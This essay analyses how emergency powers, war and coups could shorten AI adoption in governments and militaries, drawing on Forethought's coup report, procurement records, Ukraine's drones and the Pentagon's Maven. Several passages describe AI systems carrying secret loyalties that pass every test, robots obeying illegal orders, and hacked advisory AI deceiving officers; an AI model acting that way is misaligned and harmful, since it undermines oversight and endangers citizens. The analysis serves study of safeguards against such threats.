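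## How war and emergencies shorten the timeline

A ruler may be able to shorten the delays that sceptics expect without breaking any law. When a crisis leaves no time for the normal process, most democracies let their governments buy without competitive bidding, waive their own rules and give unusual orders to companies and workers.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how war and emergencies could bring AI into the state with little scrutiny. An army that fears losing a war may deploy badly tested AI because it considers defeat worse. A head of state may respond to a pandemic, a natural disaster or political unrest by deploying AI under emergency powers, with minimal oversight from the public or other branches of government. In one scenario, rising tension with a rival leads an army to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state wants the robots to obey him, and officials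 are in a hurry. The robots' training doesn't specify whether his orders or the law come first, and they end up obeying some illegal orders.

Davidson and his co-authors also expect competition between armies to speed up deployment even without a war. They think people could easily dismiss warnings about coups as speculative if a rival were about to pull ahead.

### What emergency law allows

When the pandemic began, British public bodies could award a contract without competition if the need was too urgent to meet the usual deadlines and they could not have foreseen the cause and had not created it. US federal law has a similar exception for "unusual and compelling urgency", although such contracts normally can't run for more than a year. Under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, a president can also require a company to fill government orders before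 those of its other customers.

Emergency law can also weaken workers' ability to resist replacement. Ukraine's martial law bans strikes, and a law passed in March 2022, within weeks of the Russian invasion, let employers suspend parts of their collective agreements. Under such a law, a union contract that might have delayed automation for years in peacetime could lose much of its force almost immediately.

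The Pentagon adopted wartime methods before it was at war with Iran. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the first strikes, Hegseth sent its leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to eliminate "blockers" in areas including authorizations to operate, testing, certification and contracting. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

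He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Forethought had warned about similar reasoning nine months earlier, and competition with other countries was enough to prompt it. Congress can still protect a safeguard by writing it into law, since the board can't waive statutes. But some important safeguards, including the directive on autonomous weapons, are only Pentagon policy.

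### Britain in the pandemic

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) shows how quickly a government can set aside its purchasing rules. By the end of July 2020, British public bodies had awarded more than 8,600 pandemic contracts worth £18 billion. They awarded £10.5 billion of this without competition and less than £0.2 billion through a new competition. Most of the rest went to suppliers already on approved lists.

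Officials skipped some checks as well as competitive bidding. They awarded £1.5 billion to 71 suppliers of protective equipment before they had a standard way to examine suppliers' finances. They also awarded some contracts after the work had begun, including a £3.2 million Cabinet Office contract awarded on 21 July for services that had started on 14 March.

In November 2020 the health department put the failure rate of the equipment it had received at only 0.5 percent by volume. But about two years after the first purchases, the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* found that the department was still dealing with 176 contracts that might not give full value for money, with an estimated £2.7 billion at risk.

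The UK government kept awarding contracts without competition after the first months of the pandemic. The Institute for Government's *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts* accepted that the crisis was arguably unforeseen in March and April 2020, but found later awards of this kind hard to justify. ICAEW's *Government handling of COVID-19 testing contracts criticised* (2022) reports that the testing company Randox and its partner received £463.5 million in contracts without competition between January 2020 and December 2021. The Procurement Act 2023 has since given ministers a standing power to allow direct awards when they consider it necessary to protect life or public order, subject to Parliament's approval. A government could presumably use that power during riots.

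Most of this money bought masks, gowns and tests, so it shows how fast a government can relax its purchasing rules but not how fast software can replace staff. The purchasing needed more people, so the government moved about 450 staff from several departments to do it.

On 20 March 2020, British ministers announced an emergency scheme to pay the wages of idle workers, and employers could claim from 20 April. The tax authority could build the digital service in a month because it already held payroll records for nearly every employee. It checked claims automatically, and later estimated that roughly 5 percent of the money had been paid out because of error or fraud.

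The health service's contact-tracing app took longer. In a trial on the Isle of Wight, it detected only about 4 percent of nearby iPhones, and ministers had no power to change how those phones worked. The government abandoned the app in June and released a different one in September. Meanwhile, it recruited about 25,000 people to trace contacts by phone.

The nearest thing to substitution came in England's schools. Ministers cancelled exams in March 2020, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set the grades that examiners would normally have decided. On 13 August the model lowered about 39 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Students protested, and four days later the government went back to the teachers' grades. The emergency had put an algorithm into use nationwide within five months. Public anger reversed the decision, but it can do that only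 when a government has to care about it.

### Drones and robots in Ukraine

CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* compares how long each stage of acquiring a weapon took in Ukraine before and after the full-scale invasion of February 2022.

| Stage | Before the invasion | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
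| Design and prototype | 3–20 years | Weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

The comparison makes the reforms look somewhat better than they were, because a cheap drone built from commercial parts is easier to design and produce than the heavier weapons Ukraine used to buy. But the government also removed whole steps. A new weapon now needs only permission for use in battle instead of full adoption into the armed forces, and the manufacturer submits five documents to get that permission. Commanders can buy drones themselves, and military inspectors don't usually oversee production at private firms.

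For a drone that already exists as a prototype, the fastest times add up to about four and a half months: two weeks for approval, a month for the contract and three months for production, which is two thirds of the total. According to Babel's *Ukraine has 28 drone models of its own production in service*, the defence ministry didn't simplify approval until autumn 2022, more than six months into the invasion, when it cut the time from about two years to between three and five weeks.

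These shortcuts are supposed to be temporary. The battlefield permits are valid only in wartime, and officials expect the full process to return afterwards. So far, though, the government has extended and loosened the rules. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement* describes how a purchasing experiment from March 2023, which ministers had to renew every year, became a permanent procedure, though it applies only while martial law lasts, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law*. In March 2026 the government also stopped requiring the state to confirm an urgent need for a product before approving it, according to the World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026).

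Robots have taken over some dangerous jobs in Ukraine. Supply and evacuation missions by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade now uses robots for all its battlefield evacuations, so stretcher teams no longer have to cross open ground.

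The army still needs people to run its drones and robots. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and cites an executive's estimate that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that in late 2025 a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldier present. It was remote-controlled, and someone had to service and reload it every 48 hours. If the operators and mechanics refused to work, such robots would soon be useless.

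AI has made some operators easier to replace. CSIS reports that navigation and targeting software raised the success rate of strikes by cheap drones from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent, partly by compensating for pilots' stress and lack of skill. Full autonomy is also getting closer. In November 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe 2026) described an attack that Russian drones defeated. A month later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola 2026) reported a manufacturer's account of AI driving robots on a mission that would otherwise have occupied human drivers for most of a day.

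Ukraine uses machines mainly because it lacks soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 percent of the people they should have. About 200,000 troops are absent without leave, and around 2 million men are avoiding mobilisation. Many have good reasons to stay away, but in Sharp's terms they are withholding their labour from the state. Machines help the army keep fighting without them, and can do the same for a government that wants to attack another country or its own citizens.

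Even so, Ukraine took years to deploy ground robots widely. It first paid for them and opened a school for their operators in November 2024, almost three years into the invasion, and mass use came in 2026. Part of that time went on developing the technology, so not all of it was adoption lag. Many early robots had a control range of only two to five kilometres, while supply routes now stretch to 15 or 20.

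### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it.

But the Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017, years before the war, and by 2024 the version used by the command responsible for the Middle East combined data from 179 sources. Officers had practised with it in repeated exercises. There is little public evidence that the Pentagon skipped important approvals to use Maven in Iran, and it had less need to, because it had done most of the preparation in the previous nine years.

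The war helped make Maven permanent. On 9 March, nine days after the first strikes, the deputy defence secretary told officials that Maven would become a "program of record", with its own long-term place in the budget.

Maven also shows how much AI assistance can reduce the number of people a state needs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting team of about 20 performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People still check the AI's labels and order the strikes, so the work would stop if they refused, but the army would depend on only about 1 percent as many people. An exercise is easier than a war, and better sensors and communications probably account for some of the difference.

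The campaign slowed after the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, perhaps because planners had prepared the opening strikes in advance. On the first day, bombs hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a US investigation reportedly found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't show that AI chose the school, but the strike shows how many people a mistake can kill when an army attacks this many targets in a day.

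### What a decree can shorten

Suppose an agency wants AI to decide benefit claims. Normally it spends two years awarding a contract, then a year getting security approval, then a year reorganising the office. The reorganisation includes three months of testing and impact assessments, and nine months of preparing records, connecting the AI to them and training staff. In an emergency the agency orders through an existing contract, gets a five-week security review like the one GSA announced in 2025, and uses a waiver to skip the tests.

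| Step | Normal times | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 24 months | 1 month |
| Security approval | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| Testing and impact assessment | 3 months | None |
| Records, connections and training | 9 months | 9 months |
| Total | 48 months | About 11 months |

The emergency shortens the wait by about three years, entirely by reducing paperwork. Technical work rises from less than a fifth of the wait to about four fifths. The five weeks in the example cover only the final review, so a new product would take longer unless the agency also waived the earlier steps.

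The emergency would also save less time if the agency normally did these steps at the same time. The normal wait would then be the two years the contract takes, and the emergency would cut it to the nine months the technical work takes.

Leaders can order people to do technical work faster, but that doesn't guarantee the work will be finished on time. In January 2026, Hegseth complained that too much of the Pentagon's data was "stranded" in separate databases, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the Pentagon's branches 30 days to list their data. A list helps developers find a database, but someone still has to correct the database's errors and make it work with others. The Pentagon also took about seven months to replace Claude, despite Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

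AI may shorten this part as well. If it could convert the records and write the connections, cutting the nine months to three, the agency in the example would have its system in about five months. Training might take less time too, since an office that dismisses its caseworkers doesn't have to teach them to use the software. The office would still need a few people who could tell when the AI was wrong, and because of the waiver, nobody would have tested it beforehand.

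A government that suspends its rules in an emergency still has to wait for robots to be built. If one factory makes 500 police robots a month, a force of 10,000 takes 20 months. The government could order other manufacturers to switch to robots, but they would need parts, tools and trained workers. A ruler who wanted only 1,000 robots to guard the capital could have them in two months.

### Why governments may fall back on what they know

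Sceptics can reply that leaders in a crisis turn to people they trust and systems they have used before. They have little time to test anything new, and a failure would do more damage than usual.

Britain's response to COVID-19 supports the arguments about institutional friction, because the government still relied on personal connections, existing records and human judgment. Officials set up a high-priority lane for offers of protective equipment that came through ministers' offices, members of Parliament, health professionals and other officials, because they considered these offers more credible or urgent. About 10 percent of suppliers in that lane won contracts (47 of 493), compared with 0.7 percent in the ordinary lane (104 of 14,892). Some of the gap may reflect better offers, but personal connections clearly helped suppliers get attention. The government also ran its wage scheme on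 payroll records it already had, and it accepted teachers' grades over those from the exam regulator Ofqual's model after the model's results were widely criticized.

The war with Iran also fits this pattern, but the familiar system was Claude, which had become too important to remove, according to a report that The Decoder cites. A preference for familiar tools protects human staff only while AI is unfamiliar. Few officials had used a language model in 2020, but by September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's personnel had used its AI portal. In the next emergency, many offices may find it easier to give more work to the AI they already have than to recruit and train people.

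Ukraine is the clearest exception to this pattern of delay. In the middle of a war, it turned to hundreds of new companies and unfamiliar weapons because its state-owned arms industry couldn't supply what the army needed and it didn't have enough soldiers. Governments seem to stick with familiar people and methods while these work, and to take much bigger risks when those run out.

A ruler whose police begin to refuse orders during mass protests would also be short of people. He could suspend purchasing rules and ban strikes in a day, but protests can bring down a government in weeks, so he would have to rely on machines he already owned or could buy ready-made.

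## Whether a coup could skip the normal steps

A general who seized power could buy robots without competitive bidding and replace clerks without negotiating with their union. He could also ignore courts, privacy law and security reviews. If these were the main obstacles to replacing state workers, a coup would quickly remove them, and the delay they cause would offer no protection from the people most willing to abuse AI.

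But a government with emergency powers can already skip most of these steps lawfully. In the example of the benefits agency, the wait under emergency powers was still about 11 months, nine of them for technical work. A coup leader who also skipped what remained of the contract and security review would save only about two more months. The technical work would remain, and it might take longer if the people who understood the records had fled or were on strike.

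Nobody can install AI across a state in the time a coup takes. The 1991 attempt against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev lasted three days, and Turkey's failed coup of 2016 was over by the next day. AI can help a plotter only if it is already in place, if he brings it from outside the state, or if his human supporters win first and he adds it later.

### What has to work on the first day

Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He thinks officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that Singh rejects two older views. One treats a coup as a battle, which the more skilful side wins, and the other as an election among officers, who back the side they prefer.

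Suppose an officer loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side and 2 points if he supports a coup he considers wrong. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, his expected loss is 2 + 10(1 − p) if he supports it and 10p if he opposes it. Supporting it has the smaller expected loss when p is above 0.6, so he will go along with a coup he considers wrong if he thinks it is more than 60 percent likely to succeed. His decision makes the next officer more likely to do the same.

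Plotters therefore need to look as if they have already won. They typically seize broadcasters, occupy well-known buildings and announce that senior commanders support them. Davidson described another tactic to Filan: plotters gather the top commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. These tactics require some armed units to follow orders and the rest to do nothing, but they don't require a working tax office.

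Obedient machines would help plotters at this point because they would follow orders no matter who seemed likely to win. In 1991, according to Orbach, the Soviet plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their own troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment. With a few hundred armed robots, they would have had less reason to fear disobedience.

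Machines wouldn't solve every problem for coup plotters. In Turkey the rebels seized a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach thinks the rebels followed Singh's advice and that it no longer works in a country with so many channels. But in WNYC Studios' *breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, Singh called for plotters to control the main stations and shut down the others, which the Turkish rebels failed to do.

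Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology, and points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In February 1936, rebel officers in Japan held large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were starting to lean towards them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Officers who considered him divine could not keep supporting it, and it collapsed within days. An AI force would have responded to the emperor's order only if its designers had ranked him above its commander.

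### Four ways to use military AI

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. An army might build its systems to obey one leader, who later orders them to seize power. A developer might hide a loyalty to himself in systems that pass every test and serve the army normally until he calls on them. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might take control of some of the army's machines and disable others. Or someone might secretly build a new force, with AI doing the design and manufacturing that once needed thousands of workers.

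Forethought says that "all but the last" of these routes require the state's military to have deployed AI already. Slow adoption therefore protects against three of the four. Without autonomous weapons, an army has no machines that could follow illegal orders, have secret loyalties or be hacked. Most armies still had almost no autonomous weapons in late 2026. Even in Ukraine, almost all drones and robots needed human operators.

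This protection lasts only until the machines arrive. The usual approval steps may also be poor at finding a hidden loyalty. Forethought warns that the time to prevent one may come long before the army buys anything, when a developer's internal AI begins to help train its successors. Even with a two-year purchasing process and a thorough security review, the army could approve a system that was disloyal before bidding began.

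Slow adoption might even make a secretly built force more dangerous, since the army it had to defeat would be less advanced. But this route depends more than the others on advanced technology. Davidson told Filan that it relies heavily on what extremely capable AI could do with a small amount of physical infrastructure. The plotters would also have to obtain factories, materials and electricity without attracting attention.

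A plotter might find it easier to get the state to pay. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenaries, marched them towards Moscow before turning back. Russia had funded and armed Wagner for its own wars. Forethought suggests that a head of state or senior officer could similarly misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard. Audits and purchasing rules offer real protection because they force officials to explain what they are buying and who will control it.

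In another of Forethought's scenarios, which requires no armed machines, officers come to rely on one AI system for advice, and conspirators hack it to send them all a message at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. If Singh is right about how officers choose sides, such a message could help the conspirators more than several battalions would. AI that gives advice is also spreading much faster than autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon's AI portal shows. Officers could still phone one another, and would be harder to fool if they used several models. But the frictions that keep soldiers in their jobs do little to prevent this kind of deception.

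### The months after a coup

If a coup succeeds with human supporters, the new ruler can bring in AI afterwards. Forethought warns that he could use it to replace people who strike or refuse to cooperate, and later the allies who helped him take power. With such AI, the officers who handed back power in Ghana might have been able to keep it.

Even a new ruler who ignores the law needs human help until the AI works, and he could lose power before then. Suppose he has a 5 percent chance each month of losing power because soldiers, officials or allies turn against him. If he needs nine months to get AI running in the main ministries, he has about a 37 percent chance of losing power first (1 − 0.95⁹). If AI does most of the technical work and cuts this to three months, the chance is 14 percent. If he has to wait 20 months for a factory to build 10,000 police robots, the chance is 64 percent.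 The true monthly risk is unknown and probably highest in the first weeks.

State workers may have more leverage in the months after the coup than at any time before it. The ruler has to pay the army, keep the electricity on and persuade foreign governments that he is in charge. Clerks can strike or withhold what they know about the records. AI suppliers might refuse to work for him, though any models he had already downloaded would keep running.

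An allied officer who helps the ruler install a robot guard is helping to make himself unnecessary, so he has a reason to block the project or insist on controlling some of the machines. The ruler can reduce this resistance by replacing strikers first, which his allies will probably welcome. By the time he moves to replace the allies, he may have enough machines to do without them. Each ally may also hope to be among the few he keeps, which makes it harder for them to act together.

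### Takeover by an elected leader

An elected head of state can take over gradually by removing the checks on his own power. Political scientists call this an *executive coup*. Davidson's main example in his interview with Filan is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader can fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists over many years, so people may disagree about when such a coup happened.

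This gives him time to remove institutional frictions lawfully. If there are six and each takes eight months to remove, he can remove them all within a four-year US presidential term, even one at a time. Some take less time, as US federal unions found in 2025. Leaders can have ordinary reasons for any of these changes, such as saving money, so opponents can't easily tell whether one is the start of a takeover.

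AI could help such a leader before it replaces many people. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. If AI let the same staff at a tax authority investigate 20,000 businesses a year instead of 1,000, a leader could have them examine every company that donates to the opposition, without passing a new law. Staff could still object, but each investigation would need far fewer of them to cooperate.

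Human soldiers might refuse to help a president carry out a coup, but Davidson told Filan that it might currently be legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. Today's drones don't check whether an order is lawful, and a president could argue that robots shouldn't either. Davidson believes this would violate the intention of the Constitution, but the text doesn't mention robot armies.

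Such a president would probably use as little force as possible, because he would benefit from appearing legitimate. Davidson imagines him ignoring one check after another, and sending machines to clear a protest that soldiers would have refused to clear. Officials who resisted would lose their jobs or go to prison, and nobody would need to announce a coup.

In an interview with the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, another co-author of the Forethought report, discussed why existing institutions might fail to stop a coup. AI may already have replaced some of the government and court employees who would have objected, and it may have no good way to report wrongdoing. She also expects softer methods, such as turning public opinion against rivals and making deals with them, to matter more than robot armies. Slow military adoption of AI would not prevent these softer methods.

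### Objections to the coup thesis

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* acknowledges. Forethought argues that this is because human soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If so, the historical record is weak evidence about an army of machines, but better evidence about an army that is still mostly human, provided that the human soldiers would fight a small automated force rather than wait to see who won.

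Filan asked why other people wouldn't use AI to stop a plotter. Davidson answered that the plotter might have much better AI than they did. Even if they had equally good AI, they couldn't install it on government-controlled robots. Their AI could recommend that a ministry refuse an order, but it would have no legal authority to act for the ministry.

Davidson also knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its products to stage a coup. He said this was because such a company needs soldiers to operate its weapons and other suppliers to join in. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a developer whose AI designed everything the army bought would not need other suppliers.

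A company would still face obstacles that a president would not. Filan argued that an executive who can train an AI to hide its loyalty should worry that it is also hiding goals of its own. Davidson at first doubted this would stop the executive, who might trust his own tests. But Davidson granted that a plotter would have to spread his AI faster than competitors spread theirs, so fear of losing control of it might deter him. An executive also risks exposure years later if someone tests an old copy of the model with better methods. An army uses hundreds of specialised systems, so a loyalty hidden in one general model might not carry over to the weapons it helps design. A president can avoid the need for secrecy by demanding loyalty openly.

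Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, but called the number "very made up". To justify it, he supposed that a coup requires two steps with a 40 percent chance each, which would give 16 percent, not 10. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a president. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it is too rough to use for judging how much slow adoption reduces that danger.

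### Proposed safeguards

Having several suppliers of military AI, as Forethought recommends, is partly a defence against hidden loyalties. Buying robots from several manufacturers isn't enough if they all used the same developer's AI to design their products. Davidson suggested to Filan that each robot could run two companies' models, one to control it and another that could shut it down. If each model has a 5 percent chance of being loyal to a plotter, independently of the other, the chance that both are is 0.25 percent. But using two models would make the robots less reliable. If each model wrongly stops the robot on 1 percent of missions, the robot will fail on about 2 percent of them.

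Auditors can also look for hidden loyalties directly. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes testing a model's behavior and examining its internal numbers for signs of tampering. It also recommends voluntary federal security standards, which a developer planning a coup could ignore. Davidson suggested a more demanding measure, in which developers would deposit a copy of each model with a trusted body. Auditors could test the copy again years later, so a plotter would also have to evade methods invented after the deposit.

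Forethought's proposal to make AI follow the law over a leader's orders would be hard to carry out in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about what the law requires. If the AI then deferred to a court or committee, the members of that body could stage a coup themselves. Davidson suggested that AI could instead predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith.

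Filan objected that AI might enforce the law too well. The United States exists because American colonists broke British law, and an army that always upheld the law might have stopped them. Davidson agreed this was a real difficulty, and added that anyone who automates an army is deciding in advance, perhaps without realising it, which side it will take in a crisis.

Forethought tentatively proposes a simpler rule that would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising, which would preserve their leverage where the public most needs it. But the rule would also have to cover police robots and general-purpose machines that someone could quickly arm.

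The most direct safeguard is to limit how much force one person can command. Forethought suggests giving small groups of machines to different officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, possibly with a judge who can veto them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also calls for several independent authorisations before military AI takes extreme actions. Suppose an army has 10,000 machines, no officer controls more than 100, and a plotter needs 1,000, so he has to persuade ten officers. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, all ten will agree only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The limit restores some of the dependence on people that automation removed, but it protects the public less if the plotter can choose the officers.

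A powerful leader might abolish these safeguards. Forethought replies that some would be hard to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens this reply, since the Pentagon avoided the company's terms by switching to other models.

Forethought's argument about motives is stronger. Many people who would seize power if they had an easy opportunity might not spend years creating one. A safeguard that a determined leader could remove may still stop them, and so may an ordinary delay in buying military AI. But officials who want to speed up adoption may see safeguards such as a second supplier or a judge's veto as more delays. Congress could prevent the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board from removing these safeguards by writing them into law before the army had many autonomous weapons.
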